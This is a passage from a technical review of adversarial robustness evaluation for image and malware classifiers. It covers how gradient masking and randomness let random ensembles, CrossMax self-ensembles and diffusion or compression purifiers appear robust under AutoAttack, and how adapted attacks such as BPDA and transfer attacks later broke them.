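Chaudhary and Doppalpudi take the lower success rates of the black-box attacks as a sign of "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". The pattern is somewhat reassuring, because Square Attack should have done better than PGD if the defence had only disabled the gradients and left the scores informative.

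But this defence uses rounding and randomness, and each can hinder both PGD and Square Attack. *Beware the Black-Box* left score-based attacks out of its experiments partly because a form of gradient masking can neutralise these attacks.

Square Attack may also be poorly suited to this problem, because it relies on neighbouring pixels having similar effects. Here the input is a list of 2,381 measurements, such as file size and the number of imported functions, and neighbouring entries may have little to do with each other. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi report no Square Attack result for the undefended classifier, so a reader cannot tell how much of the attack's failure comes from the defence.

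The attack with BPDA and averaging is better evidence, because it addresses both the rounding and the randomness. An attack adapted to the defence should do at least as well as one that ignores it, but this one succeeded less often than plain PGD, possibly because the settings differed. Even without a defence, the gradient attacks succeeded on only 68% to 75% of samples, so they may have been weak. The defence may well make the classifier more robust, but Square Attack's 24.3% is poor evidence for it.

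## Random ensembles of models that hide their gradients

Masked gradients stop PGD, and randomly varying scores stop Square Attack. A defence that combines the two can keep a high robust accuracy under AutoAttack even if nearly every image has an adversarial example. This has happened at least twice, once with misleading models that researchers built to study the problem and once with a defence that its designers believed worked.

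### A front end that barely changes the image

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) wrote *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* to document how far AutoAttack can overstate robustness. They did not propose a defence. They had run AutoAttack on randomised models without knowing that it could fail on such models.

Each model has a front end and a backbone. The front end, f, is a small convolutional network that takes an image x and outputs another image of the same size. The backbone, h, is an ordinary classifier, such as a ResNet, that labels this output, so the whole model computes h(f(x)).

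The front end is a DnCNN, a network designed to remove random noise from photographs. Its skip connection adds the original image to the output of the other layers, so those layers only have to compute a correction. If the correction is close to zero, the image passes through almost unchanged. Skip connections normally help gradients travel through a deep network, and DnCNN contains no rounding or compression, so someone reading the code would see no obvious reason for a gradient attack to fail.

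Boytsov and colleagues trained the combined model on images that PGD had altered, as in adversarial training. They froze the backbone and trained only the front end. They used a tiny learning rate, around 10⁻⁶, and made at most one pass through the training images, whereas adversarial training usually takes dozens. The resulting models were as accurate on unaltered images as the backbone alone and resisted gradient attacks unusually well. Boytsov and colleagues report that this recipe worked every time, on three datasets and several kinds of backbone.

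The last step was to combine three of these models into a random ensemble. Each time someone requests a prediction or a gradient, the ensemble picks one of the three models at random. (One passage in the paper instead describes a mixture with random weights. Either way, the same image can get a different score each time.)

### Why both parts are needed

The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models built on ResNet-18, measured on 500 test images with ε = 8/255. Zero-order PGD estimates the gradient by changing a few pixels at a time and comparing the scores. The BPDA attack, explained below, bypasses the front end.

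| Model | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | Zero-order PGD | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no front end | 91% | 0% | 1% | 3% | Not run |
| One model with a front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Three models, no front end | 92% | 2% | 76% | 66% | Not run |
| Three models with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

The 99% intervals extend at most six points either way.

With one model, the front end stopped PGD but not Square Attack. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy by only three points. Auto-PGD and targeted FAB still left accuracy at 75%, while Square Attack reduced it to 1%, the same as without the front end. The complete AutoAttack would therefore have measured this model's robustness correctly.

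The third row is the control, an ensemble of three ordinary networks with no front end. Choosing among them at random is enough to raise accuracy under Square Attack from 1% to 76%. The two scores that Square Attack compares may now come from different networks. But plain PGD still reduces accuracy to 2%, even without averaging its gradients over several runs. Boytsov and colleagues had not expected this. They found that the networks are so similar that an adversarial example for one usually works on the others, so it hardly matters which network supplies the gradient.

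Neither Auto-PGD nor Square Attack works against a random ensemble of models that hide their gradients. Boytsov and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with gradients averaged over 20 passes, followed by Square Attack, and accuracy was still 70%. This was a stronger test than AutoAttack's own rand version, which doesn't include Square Attack. They call AutoAttack's warning about randomised models easy to miss, but an evaluator who follows it and switches to the rand version loses the only attack in AutoAttack that doesn't need gradients.

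An evaluator can also make a model random by accident. Many networks use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. If the evaluator forgets to take such a network out of training mode before testing it, dropout stays on and the scores vary in much the same way.

In the ImageNet control, by contrast, an ensemble of three ordinary ResNet-18 networks had 2% accuracy under Square Attack, the same as a single network. Ensembles of the other ImageNet backbones also matched their single models to within one percentage point. This would happen if the three networks were copies of one published model, since choosing between identical copies adds no randomness. With front ends, the ResNet-18 ensemble had 48% accuracy under Square Attack, so the three front ends evidently differed enough to disrupt the attack.

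The best random ensembles used vision transformers as backbones. The table compares them with the highest AutoAttack figures that Boytsov and colleagues found on RobustBench. ε is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | No attack | Auto-PGD and Square Attack | BPDA | Best on RobustBench at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 74% | 1% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86% | 54% | 3% | 42.7% |
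| ImageNet | 82% | 63% | 0% | 59.6% |

On these figures, the ensembles match or beat the most robust models known and are more accurate on unaltered images. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, but the designer of a randomised defence can still run AutoAttack and compare the result with the leaderboard.

### Going around the front end

The attack that broke these models is simple. Because the front end returns nearly the same image it receives, an attacker can leave it out when computing the gradient:

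use ∇h(x) in place of ∇ₓ h(f(x))

This is the "output equals input" form of BPDA. Ten steps with five restarts were enough.

A second method is a transfer attack, in which the attacker runs Auto-PGD on the backbone alone and submits the resulting images to the whole model. Both methods require someone to look at the architecture and notice that the front end does very little. AutoAttack treats the model as a single function, so it keeps using the misleading gradient.

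It is less clear why the gradient is misleading. Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical faults by recording the gradients during PGD on models with a ResNet-152 backbone, using 500 images from each dataset. No gradient was infinite or undefined. Only 10% to 30% of the values were smaller than 0.01, as in ordinary models. The front-end models differed mainly in having more extreme values at both ends, by a factor of 10 to 100. These results rule out the rounding problem that ruined cross-entropy attacks on some other models.

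The training method suggests an explanation, although these experiments don't test it. The training loss falls if the model classifies PGD's images correctly, either because the model has become more robust or because PGD has become worse at finding adversarial examples. Making the model robust normally takes a long time and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. If a front end's weights have barely moved, it has probably made PGD worse at finding adversarial examples instead.

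### When the backbone has some real robustness

Boytsov and colleagues also tried backbones that had already undergone ordinary adversarial training, with a budget of 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. They attacked all of them at 8/255. The table gives the accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images under the gradient attacks, under those attacks plus Square Attack, and under the transfer attack from the backbone.

| Model and training budget | No attack | After gradient attacks | After Square Attack | Transfer attack |
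|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 2/255 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| One model, 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% |
| One model, 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| Three models, 2/255 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| Three models, 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| Three models, 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

The error is largest for the three-model ensemble trained at 2/255. Its accuracy was 90.8% ± 2.5 points under Auto-PGD and Square Attack and 18.2% ± 3.6 points under the transfer attack. The paper labels these 99% intervals, but they look more like 95% intervals, since the usual formula for 500 images gives 99% intervals of about ± 3.3 and ± 4.4 points. This doesn't affect the conclusion, because the two results are more than 70 points apart.

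AutoAttack's attacks also rank the three ensembles in the wrong order, with the one trained at 2/255 as the most robust and the one trained at 8/255 as the least. The transfer attack gives the reverse order, which is more believable because training against larger changes should help a model withstand them. AutoAttack's attacks overestimate robustness by different amounts for different ensembles, so even the ranking is unreliable.

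Square Attack overestimated robustness even on a single model. It left 41.0% accuracy on the model trained at 2/255, whereas the transfer attack left 15.2%. With an ordinary backbone, Square Attack had left 1%. Adversarial training makes a model somewhat harder for Square Attack to fool, so the only component attack that could get past the front end was now too weak to give an accurate figure. Targeted FAB broke no further images on any of the three single models.

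### Random ensembles with usable gradients

These failures could mean that AutoAttack cannot test random ensembles at all. To find out, Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles from a ResNet-152, a WideResNet and a vision transformer. They trained the networks with ordinary adversarial training and added no front ends.

| Training budget | PGD on each network, average | PGD on the ensemble | AutoAttack on the ensemble |
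|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30% | 64% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 47% | 67% | 42% |
| 8/255 | 52% | 64% | 47% |

Plain PGD now fails because each step may follow a different network, and an adversarial example for one architecture is less likely to work on the others. AutoAttack, which averages the gradients, lowers accuracy to slightly below the average for the separate networks. Randomness alone is therefore not a serious obstacle to AutoAttack. Averaging recovers useful information if each gradient contains some, but the average of many misleading gradients is still misleading.

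Square Attack could also work against a simple random ensemble if the attacker adapted it. Suppose a service picks one of three networks at random for each query. An attacker who submits the same image repeatedly will see only three different sets of scores, and needs 5.5 queries on average to see all three. The mean of the three sets is fixed for a given image, so Square Attack could compare means instead of single scores. The 74% in the first table is partly due to running Square Attack without such a change.

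### Signs that something was wrong

Boytsov and colleagues describe several results that point to gradient masking. In one, accuracy falls quickly as the attack budget ε grows on adversarially trained models without a front end, but much more slowly on models with one. Accuracy on the models with a front end is still above zero at ε = 1, where a working attack should succeed every time.

Another sign is that the black-box attacks do better than the gradient attacks. For comparison, Boytsov and colleagues ran standard and zero-order PGD on three ordinary adversarially trained ResNets, using 2,000 images. Accuracy was 42% to 53% under standard PGD and 53% to 65% under zero-order PGD, so the gradient attack did better. On the front-end models, zero-order PGD did better.

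This second sign gets weaker as the defence gets more elaborate. Square Attack beats PGD by 87 points with one ordinary backbone, but by only 15 with three. On the adversarially trained ensemble at 2/255, it breaks only another 1.6% of the images after the gradient attacks have finished, or eight out of 500. RobustBench flags a model at 0.2 points, so its maintainers would still have noticed, but a reader could easily mistake so small a difference for a normal result.

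The claimed 90.8% accuracy is also high enough that an evaluator should first suspect the attack was too weak. It is only 3.6 points below the model's accuracy on unaltered images, whereas the best CIFAR-10 model on the current leaderboard keeps 75.28% under attack, after years of work on adversarial training.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a defence that has more parts than the front-end models, and its designers intended it to work. They wanted a classifier that processes images more as people do. The human eye makes constant small movements and sees an object at several levels of sharpness, while a standard network gets one sharp, still picture.

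Their network therefore receives several versions of each image at once. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the defence reduces the 32 × 32 image to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels and enlarges each version back to the original size. It then stacks these with the full-resolution version, which gives 12 colour channels instead of three. Each version also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. The paper gives the noise strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, for pixel values from 0 to 1. Both are several times the attacker's budget of 8/255, or about 0.03.

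The second part uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer of a ResNet-152, so that every layer makes its own prediction. When they attacked the final prediction, most of the earlier layers still predicted the right class, such as "dog" for an image of a dog that the full network classified as a car. Attacks on early layers likewise had little effect on late ones. Combining the layers' predictions into what Fort and Lakshminarayanan call a self-ensemble should therefore force an attacker to fool many layers at once.

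### How CrossMax combines the predictions

Averaging the layers' logits would let one badly fooled layer outvote the rest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead propose a rule called CrossMax, inspired by auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. It works in three steps:

1. For each predictor, subtract its highest logit from all its logits.
2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any predictor now gives it.
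3. For each class, take the median over the predictors, or the k-th highest value in a self-ensemble. The class with the highest result wins.

Suppose two of three predictors are right about a photograph of a cat and an attack has completely fooled the third.

| | Cat | Dog | Cat after step 1 | Dog after step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Predictor 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
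| Predictor 3 | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |

The average logit is 3 for "cat" and about 8.7 for "dog", so averaging gives the wrong answer. Step 2 changes nothing here, because the highest value for each class is already 0. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so CrossMax gives the right answer. The attacker has to fool a second predictor to change CrossMax's answer.

The same rule makes the gradient less useful. The median for "dog" comes from predictor 2 alone, so the gradient of that score contains no information about how to change the other two. When a change to the image moves another predictor into the middle, the gradient suddenly depends on that predictor instead. CrossMax doesn't make the scores jump as a k-winners-take-all layer does, but its slope can also change abruptly. With dozens of layers and fresh noise in every run, these changes can happen constantly.

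### The AutoAttack figures

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used all four attacks in the standard version during development and the rand version for their final results. They describe the rand version as the strongest test against their models, although it leaves out Square Attack.

Their best models combine three self-ensembles from separate training runs. These are the results at ε = 8/255:

| Dataset | Adversarial training | Images attacked | No attack | Reported robust accuracy | Best RobustBench figure they cite |
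|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 128 | 90.20% | 71.88% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Light | 128 | 87.00% | 78.13% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 512 | 67.71% | 48.16% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | Light | 512 | 61.17% | 51.28% | 42.67% |

The models in the first and third rows had no adversarial training, although every leading model on RobustBench depended on it. "Light" training meant a few passes with a single-step attack. The CIFAR-10 results come from 128 images, so their 95% interval is about seven or eight points either way, too wide to support a claim about leaderboard position.

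The paper reports a robust accuracy of 48.16% for the CIFAR-100 model without adversarial training, but its table also lists 40.63% after the first attack and 37.32% after the second. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe adversarial accuracy as the network's accuracy when the attacked images are fed back to it. The most likely reason for the gap is that some images fooled the model during the attack but were classified correctly on the next run, with different noise. Both ways of counting are defensible for a randomised model, but an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success.

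### Why readable perturbations looked convincing

Fort and Lakshminarayanan offered two kinds of evidence against gradient masking. For the first, they replaced the last step of CrossMax with a plain average on a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble, which lowered robust accuracy from 57.81% to 39.06%. They argued that if this step had been masking gradients, removing it would have caused a much larger fall. But the simplified model kept the random noise and the other steps, and they tested both versions with the same AutoAttack. If those parts also hid the gradient, the 39.06% could be just as misleading.

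The second kind of evidence was visual. When a gradient attack changes an image to fool an ordinary network, the change usually looks like noise. On the multi-resolution networks, the attack produced changes that people could recognise. It turned a pear into two apples by adding an edge that divided it, and turned a white cloud into the snow on a mountain. Starting from a plain grey square, it produced recognisable pictures of all 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust.

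These attacks don't rule out masking, even though a gradient that leads from a grey square to an apple must contain real information about apples. The attacks could change the pear and the cloud by up to 128/255, sixteen times the budget in the robustness tests, and they took 400 steps. A gradient can show the general direction of "more like an apple" over large distances and still miss the small change that would fool the model within 8/255.

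Recognisable images can also come from the way an attack searches. In the same paper, Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked undefended image classifiers, adding random shifts and noise during the attack and building each change from several resolutions. These attacks also produced recognisable pictures. The multi-resolution defence has shifts, noise and low-resolution copies built in, so they have a similar effect on any gradient attack against it. Meaningful-looking gradients are also poor evidence of robustness. An earlier defence used a network trained to have image-like gradients, and its accuracy fell to 0.26% in Croce and Hein's re-tests.

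### The re-evaluation

Three months later, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence was not robust. They attacked a version whose baseline accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. They diagnosed gradient masking partly from plots of the loss around test images, and attributed it to the randomness and to CrossMax.

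They then built up an attack from standard parts:

1. They began with ordinary PGD on the complete defence.
2. They removed CrossMax from a copy of the model, attacked the copy, and transferred the images to the complete defence. This is the same idea as attacking a backbone without its front end.
3. They averaged the gradient over the defence's random choices before each step.
4. They added further refinements to PGD, and made a second version of the attack based on Auto-PGD.
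5. They counted an image as broken if either version succeeded.

In the corrected version of the paper, from February 2025, the combined attack leaves 10.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. The defence loses about 51 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100. Steps 2 and 3 deal with CrossMax and the randomness separately. AutoAttack's rand version could not do this because it averages gradients that have already passed through CrossMax.

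### An error in the attack

The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, reported accuracy close to zero. One of the defence's two designers showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) that this result came from a programming error.

The attack ran in up to 20 rounds. It limited the change in each round to 8/255, but measured it from the previous round's output instead of the original image. When Fort reproduced the attack, the total change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255. One of the published attack's images had changed by 83/255, enough for anyone to notice.

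Zhang confirmed the error when Fort reported it in December 2024, and Tramèr, the senior researcher on the re-evaluation, acknowledged it publicly two days later. Robust accuracy measured by an attack is an upper bound on the true value only if every adversarial example is within the budget. A tester can check this by comparing each final image with the original, regardless of how the attack produced it.

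Fort also ran his own attack with the correct limit. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues had attacked a simpler version of the model from a public demonstration, while Fort attacked a stronger one that uses all 54 layers of the ResNet-152. His preliminary result was more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, and he concluded that the defence keeps meaningful robustness.

That result is compatible with the corrected 13.6%, because the models and attacks were both different. It is also only an upper bound, and it gives little support to the original claim. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported 46.29% for a single ResNet-152 self-ensemble on CIFAR-100, higher than any model on the leaderboard at the time. An accuracy a little above 20% would be well below the leading adversarially trained models.

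Fort also objects to how such tests count successes, because in his view a model that changes its answer when people do has not necessarily failed. He found that some of the image changes that fooled the stronger model within 8/255 also affected people. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed an audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, as the model had.

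The usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that the right answer stays the same when the image is altered, which may sometimes be false for CIFAR images because they are so small and blurred. But two images and a short list of answers are weak evidence, and Fort doesn't report how the audience classified the unaltered versions. Changes in the right answer would explain the fall from 47.9% to 13.6% only if about a third of all the test images looked like something else to people after a change of at most 3% in each colour value.

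## Purification defences and wrongly computed gradients

A purification defence puts a generative model, which is trained to produce realistic images, in front of an ordinary classifier. The model rebuilds each image in the hope of removing the attacker's changes. Boytsov and colleagues' models also had a network in front of the classifier, but it returned nearly the same image it received. A defender can add purification to an existing classifier without retraining anything, and unlike adversarial training, it isn't designed around one kind of attack.

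The best-known example is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. Under AutoAttack, it had higher robust accuracy than the best adversarially trained models it was compared with. Later tests measured a robust accuracy more than 20 percentage points lower, mainly because the original attack had used poor gradients.

### How DiffPure works

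A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images a little at a time. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise. DiffPure starts from the attacked image instead:

1. Add noise to the attacked image xₐ, giving √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise in many small steps, each of which also adds a little fresh randomness.
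3. Classify the result.

The value of α falls from 1 towards 0 as the defender adds more noise. The defender needs enough noise to remove the attacker's changes, but not so much that it erases the object in the picture. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure runs a tenth of the noising process and then removes the noise in 100 steps. With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.90 at that point and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, on a scale where colour values run from −1 to 1. That is about five times the attacker's maximum change to a value, which is 0.063 on the same scale.

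Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. This result applies to whole collections of images, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular attacked image returns to the right class. They also prove an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the original. That limit is lowest without any purification, so it doesn't show that DiffPure removes the attack either, and the case for the defence depends on experiments.

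### Why the exact gradient needs so much memory

Each of the 100 steps runs a large network. To compute a gradient in the ordinary way, the software must keep the intermediate results of every step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 steps on a graphics card with 40 GB of memory. Evaluators have tried several ways around this:

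- BPDA in its "output equals input" form leaves the purifier out of the gradient.
- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, solves a second equation that retraces the denoising process and recomputes the intermediate results along the way. Memory use stays constant. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.
- Lee and Kim's surrogate process removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, for example five. The attacker computes the gradient of this shorter process directly and uses it against the full defence.
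- Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the others when it needs them. This gives the full gradient in exchange for more computing time. *ADBM* (2024) combines it with PGD and heavy averaging to attack DiffPure.

Nie and colleagues checked the adjoint method on a one-dimensional problem with a known answer, where its error shrank as the solver's steps got smaller. They also found that smaller steps barely changed DiffPure's robust accuracy. Neither check shows that the gradient was good enough to guide an attack through a deep network.

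To compute gradients, BPDA treats a purifier's output as equal to its input, which is a fair approximation for blurring and JPEG compression but not for diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares several purifiers on unaltered images and shows that blurring and JPEG compression barely change them, while diffusion purifiers change them considerably.

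### DiffPure's falling accuracy

The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with a WideResNet classifier. All the attacks average over the defence's randomness, and each result comes from 512 images.

| Evaluators | Attack | Gradient through the purifier | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA | Left out | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
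| Lee and Kim | PGD | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Surrogate process | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Surrogate process | 46.84% |

Replacing the adjoint gradient with the surrogate gradient lowered accuracy under PGD by 27.5 points. With the surrogate gradient, PGD left accuracy 16.8 points lower than AutoAttack did. The sampling error is about four points either way, far too small to explain these differences.

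AutoAttack usually lowers the accuracy of adversarially trained models more than PGD does. For one such model by Gowal and colleagues, Lee and Kim report 66.01% accuracy under PGD and 63.38% under AutoAttack. An evaluator who used only AutoAttack would have judged this model and DiffPure equally robust, although their accuracies under PGD differ by 19 points.

Lee and Kim don't establish why AutoAttack did worse. Their PGD took 200 steps, compared with 100 for each run of Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD also relies on the highest loss so far, which may be high only by chance when the defence is random. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the poor performance of automatic attack frameworks against diffusion purifiers to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness.

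The errors were larger for GDMP, another diffusion purifier. BPDA had left it with 75.59% accuracy, and PGD with surrogate gradients left 24.06%. GDMP adds guidance, which pulls the purified image towards the input so that the picture keeps its content. Guidance also helps the attacker's changes to survive:

| Version of GDMP | No attack | BPDA | PGD, surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
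| Guidance by squared pixel differences | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Guidance by structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The three versions look equally robust under BPDA. A designer who relied on BPDA would probably have chosen the last version, which has the highest accuracy on unaltered images but almost no robustness.

### What Square Attack had suggested

Nie and colleagues also ran Square Attack by itself. It reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0.33%, but DiffPure's accuracy was 85.42%, well above the 70.64% under AutoAttack. They took this as direct evidence that gradient masking did not affect their result. As with the malware classifier, the inference fails because the defence's randomness can disrupt a score-based attack too.

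In another experiment, Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising steps with a deterministic version that used the same diffusion model. Accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They suggested that randomness makes the defence stronger, but it may also make the attack weaker, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

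*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) supports the second reading. In a white-box test that eliminates randomness, diffusion purifiers could not remove the perturbation. The paper concludes that they rely on randomness to evade effective attack directions. *Shared Vulnerabilities* likewise reports that purifiers seldom restore a network's original response to the image, and more often just weaken the perturbation by smoothing it.

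### One run, repeated tries or a vote

If a defence gives different answers for the same image on different runs, its robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator counts those answers. For example, an attacked image might fool the defence on 20% of independent runs.

| Chance of fooling one run | Correct on a single run | Correct on all of ten tries | Correct by majority of 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
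| 20% | 80% | 11% | 99% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 25% |

Scoring each image on a single run is appropriate when the attacker gets only one attempt. If the attacker can submit the same image again, as someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter usually can, the column for ten tries is closer to the real risk. Taking a majority vote over several runs protects against images that fool the defence only occasionally, but it makes images that succeed more than half the time even more likely to succeed. It also multiplies the computation needed for each classification by the number of runs.

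Repeated tries would also raise an undefended model's ordinary error rate. If every unaltered image had a 10% chance of a wrong answer on each run, only 35% would be classified correctly in all ten runs. An evaluator who scores attacked images this way should score unaltered images the same way, or the comparison will exaggerate the attack's effect.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, trace the apparent robustness of diffusion purifiers to two faults in earlier tests: inaccurate gradients, and scoring each attacked image on a single random purification. They report that the defence collapses once the evaluation allows an attacker to resubmit the same image. They also argue, with a proof, that a gradient attack on the whole system mainly affects the diffusion model, steering it so that its output matches an adversarial distribution instead of that of natural images.

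Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, also found that single-run scoring underestimates the risk from resubmission. They also criticise averaging gradients, because if different random purifications require different changes to the image, the average may suit none of them. Their attack therefore concentrates on the purifications that are vulnerable. Lee and Kim's 46.84% came from an attack that averages gradients over all runs and scores only one, so it could be too high for both reasons.

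Voting across purification runs may not make the defence robust. Lee and Kim combined up to 40 runs per image, which raised accuracy on unaltered images by as much as 8 points but left robust accuracy about the same. Talluri (2026) reports in the survey *AUTO-ART* that Kassis and colleagues broke majority-vote versions too.

### Comparing a defence with the model underneath

DiffPure is an adaptive test-time defence, meaning that it does extra computation on each input when classifying it. In 2022 Croce, Gowal and colleagues published recommendations for testing such defences, and Nie and colleagues followed them by adding Square Attack and reporting results for the classifier alone. Comparing against the classifier alone is essential if it already has some robustness.

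SODEF passes a network's features through a differential equation meant to carry them to a stable point. Without SODEF, the underlying CIFAR-10 model had 53.69% robust accuracy at 8/255. When Lee and Kim ran AutoAttack on the model with SODEF, using the adjoint method to compute gradients, robust accuracy was 57.76%, so the defence appeared to help. With the full gradient, it was 49.28%, lower than without SODEF. The robust accuracy of DISCO, which predicts clean colours from each pixel's surroundings, fell from 47.18% under BPDA to zero with the full gradient.

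Purification can also weaken a robust classifier. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure and adversarial training work better together than separately. But when Lee and Kim attacked an adversarially trained model by Gowal and colleagues, its accuracy was 69.03% without a diffusion purifier, 58.24% with one that added 100 steps of noise, and 52.97% with one that added 200. Their purifier used only five denoising steps, fewer than DiffPure, and more steps generally made purifiers more robust in their tests. A purifier that used all the denoising steps might therefore reduce accuracy less.

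### Compression as a purifier

Lossy compression discards fine detail, which may include the attacker's changes. It also runs much faster than diffusion, so evaluators can attack it properly. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) placed several compression models in front of a ResNet-50 and attacked them on ImageNet with ten steps of PGD.

The table shows the results at ε = 4/255. The transfer attack uses the classifier without the compressor. The last two columns show forms of BPDA, which approximate the compressor either by treating its output as equal to its input or by using a separate network trained to imitate it. JPEG rounds its values, so Räber and colleagues used a smooth version of it to compute the gradient.

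| Compressor | No attack | Transfer | Compressor's own gradient | Output equals input | Trained imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

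Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. An attack with full access to it did not lower accuracy, while one that ignored it lowered accuracy by 30 points. Räber and colleagues then replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers. After 400 steps on 5,000 images, accuracy was 79.22% with random numbers and 78.92% with the real gradient, so the gradient contained no useful information.

By contrast, CRDR's own gradient gives the strongest attack in the table, which suggests that the gradient is usable. But ten steps were too few. On 5,000 images, the high-realism version kept 36.10% accuracy after ten steps, 23.30% after 50, 20.84% after 100 and 19.22% after 400. By then accuracy had nearly levelled off at about half the ten-step result.

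Räber and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy to realism. A compressor trained for realism fills in plausible detail where it has discarded the original, such as a new leaf texture on a tree. They think this keeps the picture within the range of images the classifier was trained on, and that the invented detail obscures the attacker's changes. CRDR allows a direct comparison because a single network can produce both high-realism and low-realism output. After 400 steps, the low-realism version kept only 7.68% accuracy.

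Part of that gap exists before any attack, since the low-realism version is much less accurate on unaltered images. The high-realism version still keeps more of its original accuracy, 31% compared with 17%. Masking is harder to rule out. Räber and colleagues measured how much the loss varied around attacked images and found similar values for high and low realism (0.316 and 0.334), but only 0.054 for the bare classifier. This suggests that realism doesn't add to the masking, but both versions may have some. The study used the transfer attack as its black-box test and included no score-based attack such as Square Attack.

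### Which purification claims still stand

DiffPure's claim to beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10 does not hold up. On ImageNet at 4/255, Nie and colleagues had reported robust accuracy of 40.93% for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 and 37.89% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50. Under Lee and Kim's PGD, DiffPure fell to 38.71%, just below the adversarially trained model's 39.11%. That attack used only 20 steps, and the CRDR results show how misleading a short attack can be.

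Lee and Kim proposed a purifier that runs eight times with increasing amounts of noise. Its accuracy under attack was 55.82% on CIFAR-10 and 42.15% on ImageNet. Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had beaten DiffPure and did not design one for the new defence. When Räber and colleagues ran a small test at 8/255, PGD reduced the purifier's accuracy to about 20%. Its slowness also discourages thorough testing. It takes more than an hour to process 100 images on one graphics card, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR.

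Purification also may not protect against unfamiliar attacks as promised. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of recolouring them, while a model adversarially trained under ℓ∞ kept 4.8%. But Kassis and colleagues later designed an attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes, which diffusion models have trouble removing. In tests reported in *TARO* (2026), it reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. Those changes follow a measure of visual similarity and have no ℓ∞ limit, so the result does not measure accuracy at 8/255.

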